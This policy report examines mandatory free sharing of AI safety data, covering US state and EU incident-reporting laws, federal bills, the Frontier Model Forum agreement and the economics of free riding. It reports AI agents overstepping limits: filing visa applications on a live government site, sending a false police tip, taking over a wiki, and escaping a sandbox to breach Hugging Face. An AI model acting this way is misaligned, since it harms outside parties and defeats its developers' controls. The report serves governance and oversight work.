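# Mandatory Free Sharing of Safety Data With Industry-Wide Bodies

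## What is shared, with whom, and what "mandatory" and "free" mean

Mandatory free sharing of safety data is a policy that requires companies that build hazardous technology to give certain records, without payment, to a body that serves their whole industry. The records are mainly incident reports and test results. The body pools them and returns lessons, warnings or tools to the companies. Aviation and nuclear power have had reporting systems for decades. The idea gained urgency among developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in 2026, after several developers disclosed that their models had acted on outside computer systems during testing.

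The policy's name bundles together several decisions that a designer can take separately. An invented case makes them easier to tell apart.

### From an internal log to other developers

Suppose a developer called Larch is testing an unreleased AI agent, a model that can operate a browser and other software by itself, by having it order laboratory supplies from a mock copy of a supplier's website. The copy fails to load, so the agent finds the supplier's real site and places thirty orders there. The supplier's staff notice the orders and cancel them all. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar real incident. A model that Anthropic was testing could not load a practice version of a US government form, so it found the live State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there, none of which the department processed.

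The record starts as lines in Larch's internal log, which list the pages opened, the commands issued, and the times. Larch needs the log to run its tests, so the log is by-product data, meaning data that a company already has because it runs its business. It can't become an incident report until somebody notices the event, which can take a while. In another Anthropic episode that Hoefer describes, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company didn't detect it until late September.

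An incident report records an event in which a system caused harm or escaped its intended limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Larch's event would have been a near miss if the network filter had stopped the agent before it reached the live site. Definitions of the two differ. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for AI training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition does not require harm to outsiders. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead sorts events by their effects, into harm events and near misses. An agent that breaks out of its test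 environment and damages nothing is an incident for the agencies and a near miss for Wei and Heim, so a duty that exempts near misses would cover it only under the agencies' definition. This matters because most of the evidence may come from events that did no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

Next, somebody at Larch decides whether the report goes any further. At OpenAI, under a September 2026 framework, researchers report misbehaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. How those leaders classify an event matters a great deal. OpenAI staff knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, but the company kept quiet. It later said that the activity was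 not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

Larch's report might then go to a regulator if the law covers it, but the state laws of California, New York and Illinois probably would not. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident in those laws require actual harm, at least bodily injury, and the fourth requires both deception of the developer and a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Even a report that reaches a regulator may not be shared any further. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that Californian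 officials said the event fell below their reporting threshold, and that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, whose rules do not require developers to share the lessons routinely across the industry.

A shared body would instead remove details from the Larch file that reveal which company was involved (de-identification), compare the event with others like it, and warn every developer that an agent may go looking for the live site when its practice copy fails. Developers could then search their own logs for similar incidents, and there is some evidence that they would find them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach became known, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Public disclosure led to those findings without a shared body, but a warning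 from one would work the same way.

Larch also holds the results of the ordering test itself. An evaluation report gives the results of tests of what a system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. These are purpose-made data, which exist only because someone paid to produce them. The distinction between these data and logs is not always clear, because the agencies' practices include replaying an incident to check that strengthened controls would have caught it, which is close to running a new test. The distinction still matters for any duty to share, because a company that operates agents can hardly avoid having logs but can decide not to commission a test. Arnold and Llerena warn of this problem where a reporting duty applies only to firms that carry out a risk assessment and no law sets a minimum for the assessment.

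### Who receives a report

Where governments compel companies to report, the recipient is usually a regulator. Regulators have more power over the reporting company than other recipients do, because they can audit it, order corrections and impose penalties. These powers also make people careful about what they tell regulators. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might reflect badly on their own record.

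A neutral third party has no such powers and can therefore promise more. The standard example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US aviation regulator handed to NASA to administer because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA de-identifies the reports, and with certain exceptions the regulator cannot use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and regularly sends out feedback on hazards. Neutrality alone does not seem to be enough to get companies to take part, however. NASA also runs a copy of the scheme for American railways, and Wei and Heim report that only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined.

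An industry association can send a report directly to engineers at rival firms who are working on the same safeguard. Six large AI companies have exchanged information through one since signing a voluntary agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Associations can also set a use limit in their terms, which allows members to use shared data only for safety. However, an association loses its authority over a company that leaves, and outsiders may learn nothing about what members share.

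Public databases reach everyone, including researchers and journalists, and can reveal a pattern of harm without anyone's permission. The AI Incident Database is the best known in this field. However, most of its top contributors come from civil society, and Wei and Heim find that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from an event. In Larch's case, an outsider could submit the supplier's complaint but not the agent's log.

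A body can fit more than one of these categories. A coalition of technology companies has drafted a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduces. SAFE would take in confidential reports of incidents and near misses, and could send out reusable tests, detection rules and guidance. No single vendor would control the findings, so SAFE would be an industry scheme that operates somewhat like a neutral third party, though it is still only a proposal.

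### Compulsory, unpaid, passed on

Writers on the subject often conflate three separate choices: whether a company must share its data, whether anyone pays for the data, and whether the recipient must forward it.

"Mandatory" usually means required by law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines mandatory reporting as reporting that organisations must do under regulations, usually to a government agency. A contract can also make reporting mandatory. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that SAFE would require participating companies to disclose certain mishaps and preserve detailed records, and Cybersecurity Dive gives the draft deadline for reporting an incident to the exchange as four business days. A company can avoid these requirements by not joining SAFE, an option it would not have under a statute. In this report, a "hand-over duty"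 is a binding obligation, from law or contract, to give specified data to a shared body or an authority.

Pass-through means that the first recipient forwards the report, and it is mandatory when the recipient has no choice. A law needs pass-through if it sends Larch's report to a regulator rather than straight to a shared body, because without it the other developers will never see the report.

The three choices combine freely:

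- Compulsory but paid: a statute could oblige Larch to hand over its test results and oblige each rival that uses them to bear part of the cost of the test. Such a payment is data compensation.
- Unpaid but voluntary: a pilot who reports to NASA is under no duty to do so, and the inducement is legal protection, not money.
- Compulsory but not passed on: some US state laws require companies to assess their internal use of AI models and then restrict the state's freedom to share what it learns, a combination that Arnold and Llerena find confusing.

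A voluntary scheme can also involve money without putting a price on any report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers pay a sum before joining a reporting framework and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith.

### What "free" leaves out

"Free" can mean that the supplier of the data receives no fee, that the user pays none, or both. If Larch hands over its report without a fee but the shared body charges a subscription to read it, the data are free only in the first sense. A government that buys test results and publishes them makes them free only in the second. Which arrangement is fair, and which keeps companies testing, are questions of pricing. Either way, somebody pays for the shared body. The AI Incident Database is open to the public, but curating more than 5,000 reports over eight years takes staff. In January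 2026, the software vendor Trustible announced that it was leading the database's first group of corporate sponsors (Trustible, 2026).

The supplier also has staff costs, even when no money changes hands. Engineers have to reconstruct the event, and someone has to fill in the forms, possibly several times. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of them duplicates. Before a report goes to competitors, staff must remove trade secrets and any detail that would help an attacker.

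Legal exposure is harder to budget for. A candid report says what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer observes that this could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A National Law Review article already advises companies to conduct incident investigations under counsel's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, which can keep documents out of court. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from discovery. The survey measured stated intentions rather than behaviour, but it suggests that legal risk discourages some people from reporting.

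### Sharing and reporting

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, though both send safety information out of a company. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. Participants exchange findings before any accident happens, because they trust one another. Incident reporting starts when an event meets a defined threshold and generally runs one way, from company to authority, usually because a rule requires it. Larch's notice to a regulator would be incident reporting. An example of information sharing would be the community that the US standards agency NIST plans to set up for exchanging lessons on AI incidents, which MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes.

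A duty to hand safety data to a shared body combines the compulsion of reporting with the many-way flow of sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if joining a sharing forum exposes a company to reporting obligations, the company will limit what it says there. For the same reason, the Forum would leave near misses mostly to voluntary channels, while GovAI recommends that mandatory regimes include them. The Forum's prediction can be tested, and its members are the companies that such a duty would bind, which is a reason to test the prediction rather than simply accept it.

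### The designer's decisions, in order

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions: the policy goal, who submits and who receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, enforcement, anonymity, and what happens after a report arrives. Price is not one of the seven, but a designer can add it and make the decisions roughly in this order.

1. Decide what the scheme is for. Learning and accountability pull the design in opposite directions, since the prospect of a fine discourages candour, and Wei and Heim find few systems that serve both.
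2. Specify the data: incident reports, near misses, evaluation reports or some mixture, with a threshold that two companies would read in the same way.
3. Choose the first recipient, and check what the data's future recipients can already get by law or agreement.
4. Decide whether sharing should be compulsory.
5. Set the price for the supplier and for the user.
6. Find a legal basis for the duty, in statute, licence or contract.
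7. Write the exceptions, for instance for trade secrets and for details that would help an attacker.
8. Settle what the first recipient passes on, to whom, and with what protection for those who report. The tools include de-identification, use limits and safe harbours, which shield people who report under stated conditions from penalties or liability.
9. Plan how to find out whether the duty backfires. A fall in voluntary reports may be mere substitution, in which the same reports arrive through the mandatory channel, or it may be deterrence, in which a report or a test that would have existed without the duty never does.

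## What AI developers already share, by law and by agreement

As of December 2026, the law requires developers of frontier models to report some incidents to government authorities and publish summaries of some test results. The authorities don't have to pass the incident reports on to other developers. Six large developers also exchange findings under a voluntary agreement.

### The state laws on incidents

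California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, set the pattern for the other states. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

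1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
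4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The bill was once broader. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment that narrowed certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

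The report can be very short. The developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, so if the first report has little detail, the Office may never receive a fuller one.

The Office may forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Other developers are not on that list, and the public cannot request the reports, which are exempt from California's public-records act. The only thing the Office must share is an annual summary for the legislature and the governor, starting in 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents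 it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. An engineer could learn from such a summary that several developers had lost control of an agent, but probably not which safeguard to check.

The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no fine under the act if they don't.

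New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word but sets a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever is earlier. California's reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, which arguably gives a company more time while it works out whether its model was being deceptive.

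New York's reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may forward them to other government bodies, and it must at least consider sending them to the attorney general. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, even after the office forwards them. Starting in 2028, an annual summary may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so an active office could put more useful lessons into it than California's law calls for. According to BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, the act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Polk, a law firm, says the new office and the attorney general split enforcement, which is aimed at large developers.

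Arnold and Llerena report that Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident exactly as California and New York do, so any gap in that definition affects all three states. They also describe all the existing state laws as light-touch, since they require incident reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary.

California and New York each let a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's reporting requirements, if the state agency has designated it and its reporting requirements are equivalent or stricter. The federal rules need not require any report to the state. A plan to collect reports from state agencies and pass them to a shared body would have to account for this, because developers could end up reporting to the federal government instead.

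### The state laws on test results

Under the same laws, competitors do get some information about test results. A large developer in California or New York must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anyone can read it for free. The developer writes the summary itself and may redact what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The laws don't require it to publish the test questions, the raw results, or enough detail about the method for others to repeat the tests.

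The publication rule does not cover models that a company uses only internally, because "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party. Instead, a large developer sends the state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries, and the clause that lets the Office forward incident reports does not mention them. New York's clause does, so its office can send the summaries to other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena object to state restrictions of this kind because they think the most important information for national security will probably come from internal models. They single out Illinois as a place where that information could end up confined to a state agency.

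### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the same companies, to report serious incidents without undue delay. Reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include those that lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Property damage can therefore qualify far below California's billion-dollar threshold.

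The general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". An initial report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

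Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, though Arnold and Llerena point out that it allows them to share information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. A report shared this way would reach another government but not another developer.

Outside these jurisdictions, reporting channels are less common. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information through August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

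### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would change what AI developers share in the United States. None had become law as of the latest available record, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

HR 9477, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require reports on the widest range of events. Representative Moran, its only sponsor, introduced it in June, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed it in July as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The Secretary of Commerce would designate the models and developers it covers. Those developers would have seven days to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems, as well as certain thefts and attempted thefts of model weights.

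The bill would also require developers to report some capabilities, such as those that could materially speed up cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons, even if no incident has occurred. Developers would usually learn of such a capability by testing for it, so they would have to report some evaluation results. This raises the question of whether a duty to share results discourages testing.

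HR 9477 also has a clause on near misses, but it applies only when serious harm was reasonably likely and was "prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer, such as luck or a third party's action. If Larch's network filter had blocked its ordering agent, this clause would not apply, although another might if the agent had been trying to get around a safeguard. This limit spares the government reports of routine successes, but it also leaves out much of the evidence that a shared body would want about which safeguards work.

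The bill would require reports in a wide range of cases, but in return it offers developers strong protection. Reports would be exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws. Nobody could use them as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and governments could not use them to regulate or penalise it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The developer would remain liable for the underlying event if someone could prove the case from other sources. The Secretary could share reports with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, and those agencies would be bound by the same limits. Congressional leaders would have to be told within 48 hours of any report of imminent or ongoing serious harm. The bill has no provision for telling other developers.

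HR 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has six sponsors from both parties. In September it was still with the two House committees that received it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law, but developers would have to report two of them, unauthorised access to weights and loss of control of a model, even if no one was killed or injured. They would have 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

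State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no evident power to turn them down. This is the closest any of the three bills comes to requiring that reports be passed on, though they would still go only to governments. Everyone else would have to rely on an annual anonymised report to Congress and the President. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says that the bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on incident reporting, and that this clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would therefore largely replace the state system.

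Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers voluntarily report incidents to NIST. An incident would be any event that materially increases certain risks, even if it harmed no one. NIST would publish suitable cases and their causes in a public database, removing the names of those affected unless they consent. It would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. The bill's introduced text still has blanks for the bill number and committee.

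The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. It would not require them to share information about incidents.

Two of the three bills would require incident reports but keep them inside government. The third would share lessons from incidents with everyone, but reporting would be voluntary.

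| Measure | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | First recipient | Maximum penalty | Confidentiality | Passing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident, the same in New York and Illinois | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services | $1m per violation, large developers only | Exempt from public-records law | May go to legislature, governor, federal government or state agencies |
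| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Exempt from public-records law | May go to other government bodies |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m | Article 78 | May go to non-EU authorities under a confidentiality agreement |
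| HR 9477 (bill) | Developers the Commerce Secretary designates | Evasion of control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days; faster for imminent harm | Secretary of Commerce | $2m per violation per day | Exempt from disclosure; not usable as evidence against the developer | May go to other agencies; urgent cases need notice to Congress |
| HR 9925 (bill) | Frontier developers | Four kinds, two of them without the injury condition | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Under Secretary of Commerce | $1m per violation per day | Access only for staff who need to know | Goes to state attorneys general who opt in |
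| Warner bill | Anyone, voluntarily | Events that materially increase certain risks | None | NIST | None for incident reports | Exempt from disclosure; names removed | NIST publishes selected cases |

### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test of these rules because it was serious and public and caused no physical harm. OpenAI was measuring how well agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

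Shortly after the breach, Arnold and Llerena checked it against the four state-law triggers, using what was public at the time. Three of the triggers require actual harm, and the breach clearly met none of those. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the theft-of-weights and loss-of-control triggers whether or not OpenAI had really lost control, and the damage was far below the scale that the catastrophic-risk trigger requires.

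This last result is odd given how the law defines a catastrophic risk. The harm must come from certain kinds of conduct that worried the legislators, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents appear to have done both, but the breach was too small to trigger the law.

That leaves the deception trigger, which has several conditions, and a developer must report only if all of them hold. Arnold and Llerena find each one uncertain:

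- *Deceptive techniques against the developer.* The agents got around restrictions that OpenAI had placed on them and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every means available, and the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- *Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.* This condition is arguably met. The test, based on a benchmark called ExploitGym, was meant to elicit cyberattacks on a set task inside a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody designed it to produce an attack on a real company.
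- *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* They consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. Better cyber skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and an incident with little financial damage and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

A regulator could reasonably dispute the last point and call the incident a material increase in risk, because a model that has escaped its sandbox and attacked an outside company has shown that two of the listed kinds of conduct are possible in practice. But a developer that prefers not to report has a respectable argument on every condition and needs to win on only one. GovAI reports that Californian officials treated the breach as below their threshold, which is consistent with this reading.

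The test is also circular. Someone has to investigate to decide whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event signals greater risk, but the law requires a report only after the answer is yes. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on features that are easier to see at the start. An event would qualify if it was unexpected, if it revealed advanced capabilities in a dangerous field such as biology or cybersecurity, or if it exposed a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary.

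A broader trigger has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things. The warning about vagueness also applies to the existing state laws, because their deception trigger is vague as well as narrow.

The other rules would probably have covered the breach. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI, and the European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is injured. HR 9925 would apply if OpenAI had lost control of a model, a phrase the bill does not define. HR 9477 makes both circumventing safeguards and breaking into systems reportable, but excludes behaviour that comes solely from a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI could argue that its test was designed to elicit hacking, but could hardly argue that it was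 designed to elicit an escape. The capability clause might also have applied before the breach, if the models' hacking skills were strong enough.

Other developers would not have learned much even from a compulsory report in California. Arnold and Llerena list what the public still needed to know in July: how the sandbox worked and how hard it was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how OpenAI detected the attack and how long that took, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. An engineer at a rival firm would want the same information, but California's form does not require any of it. The details released in July came from voluntary statements by the two companies.

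### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main direct channel between competitors is the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and all Chinese developers are not members, but the Forum says it is working to bring in other frontier companies. It also says it is exploring how to share information with governments.

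The agreement covers three categories of information:

- *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws* in frontier models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- *Threats*, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, with details of the likely attackers and their methods.
- *Capabilities of concern*, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or the ability of models to act autonomously.

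The agreement has no separate category for incidents. If Larch were a member, it could perhaps describe its ordering agent as a weakness or a case of model autonomy, but the agreement does not clearly cover a full account of what went wrong and why. The Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

Members may use the information only for nine purposes: threat detection, the safety side of model development, incident-response planning, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring systems and the repair of their own vulnerabilities. For instance, a member may use what it learns to generate synthetic training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to make its model more capable in general. This limit could be hard to enforce, since the same training run may serve both purposes, and the Forum's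 account of the agreement does not explain how anyone would check.

The Forum calls the first year's results promising and says that shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and helped to develop practical resources against misuse. Its May 2026 brief gives no count of the items shared, no breakdown by member and no example of a safeguard that changed as a result. It also mentions no minimum contribution, no deadline and no penalty for withholding information. The agreement shows that rivals can set up a channel with legal protection for intellectual property and antitrust compliance, and keep it running for a year. It offers very little evidence of how much they share, which a designer would need to know before deciding whether voluntary sharing is enough. Participants in the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would be asked for more.

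### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. According to an article on Mondaq, the White House created it through Executive Order 14409, and the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency manage it. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse collects reports of flaws, checks them, removes duplicates and sends the information to software vendors and system operators so they can apply a fix.

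Gold Eagle deals with weaknesses in ordinary software, whoever wrote it, and is separate from incident reporting. It could have handled the unknown software flaw that OpenAI's agents used to get out of their sandbox, but not the fact that an agent had gone looking for one. Its participants have also had to watch a legal deadline, because the 2015 statute that protects companies from liability when they share cyber-threat information was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The Mondaq article advises companies to check whether contracts or other terms would protect them instead.

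### Where the data end up

Developers mostly receive only the data that other companies publish or choose to share. Every competitor can read the published, redacted summaries of risk assessments for newly deployed models. Each of the Forum's six members receives whatever the other five decide to send within the three categories. Vendors learn of flaws in their own products through Gold Eagle. Occasionally a company explains an incident in public, as OpenAI did in July.

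Reports of critical safety incidents, Europe's serious-incident reports and the regular summaries of risks from internal use go only to government authorities. Governments may share some of this material with one another. The annual state summaries will make a little of it public, but they will not identify the company involved and will probably omit much of what happened.

The rest stays inside the company unless someone there decides to share it. This includes most incidents that injure nobody (such as Larch's stray orders), nearly all near misses, and the full methods and results behind the published test summaries.

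## Deciding whether sharing should be compulsory

Larch would gain little by telling other developers about the stray orders. Its engineers already know that the agent went looking for the live site, so a report would mostly help developers whose agents haven't done so yet, while Larch would bear the staff costs and the legal risk. Every other developer faces the same choice when it has an incident. Each would like to read the others' reports without writing any itself, which economists call free riding. As a result, companies share fewer reports than they would all like.

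In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among priorities for AI security. The ranking shows that they would value a pool of reports, but not that they would contribute to one.

### A worked example

Suppose that ten developers have one incident each a year. Reporting an incident costs the developer that had it $2m and saves each of the other nine $0.5m, because they can fix the same weakness before it causes trouble. Each report therefore saves the others $4.5m, a net gain of $2.5m. If all ten report, their combined net gain is $25m a year.

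If sharing is voluntary, no firm will report, because a firm that reports pays $2m and gets none of the savings from its report. Even if it expects the others to report, it does better not to, because it can read their reports either way.

A law could require all ten developers to report, but a simpler rule, reciprocal access, would also work here. Under this rule, only developers that contribute may see the pool. A developer that doesn't report loses the $4.5m that the other nine reports would have saved it, so joining leaves it $2.5m better off.

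Members gain from sharing only once the pool is large enough. With four other members, the savings only just cover the cost of a report, so the pool needs six members before anyone gains. These figures are invented, and it is a coincidence that the Frontier Model Forum's agreement also has six members. Somebody may need to bring the first members in together.

Now suppose one of the ten has three incidents a year. Its reports would cost it $6m, but the pool would still save it only $4.5m. It would lose $1.5m by taking part, so it would leave.

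| Arrangement | Each of the nine others | Developer with three incidents | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Reciprocal pool without the developer that has three incidents | +$2m | $0 | +$18m |
| Compulsory reporting of every incident | +$3.5m | −$1.5m | +$30m |

One company avoids a loss of $1.5m by leaving, but the group as a whole ends up $12m worse off. Compulsory sharing would prevent this. The other nine companies could also prevent it by covering the company's loss, at about $170,000 each, but whether to pay companies for sharing is a separate question from whether to compel them.

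The company with three incidents may be careless, or it may be larger than the others or better at noticing when something goes wrong. If it is better at noticing, the developer that looks hardest for problems pays the most under the reciprocal rule. The company could also join, report one incident and keep quiet about the other two, which would leave it $2.5m better off. Reciprocal access therefore needs some way to check that members report what they have. A legal duty needs such a check too, although a penalty gives companies more reason to comply.

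Reciprocal membership is sufficient when enough members have similar numbers of incidents, someone can check their contributions, and the shared body can exclude non-members. But the excluded company in the example has the most incidents and gets no warnings, which is bad for anyone its systems might harm. The example includes only developers' savings, not the harm to those people. Including that harm would strengthen the case for getting every company into the pool.

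Some forms of reciprocity are milder. IATA, the airlines' international trade association, gives larger discounts on its data subscriptions to airlines that contribute to more of its data programmes. An airline that contributes little pays more but can still get the data.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has run a free, voluntary pool of cyberattack data since 2016. Through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs, companies and public bodies exchange machine-readable "indicators" of cyberattacks, such as malicious internet addresses. Participants must sign the terms of use, but they can receive the feed without contributing anything.

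Nearly all participants shared nothing in the early years. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), only 2 of 188 participants shared any cyber threat indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018. The inspector general called this shortage of contributors the "primary impediment" to better information. Of 17 participants who gave feedback, 11 said the indicators lacked the context needed to decide what to do.

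The later figures come from DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
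| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators depends heavily on one or two contributors. It collapsed in 2022 because a federal partner that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 largely because one cybersecurity company joined and then supplied 89% of the feed open to all participants. The totals are also uncertain, since auditors could not validate CISA's figures for 2019 and 2020 (DHS Office of Inspector General, *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, 2022).

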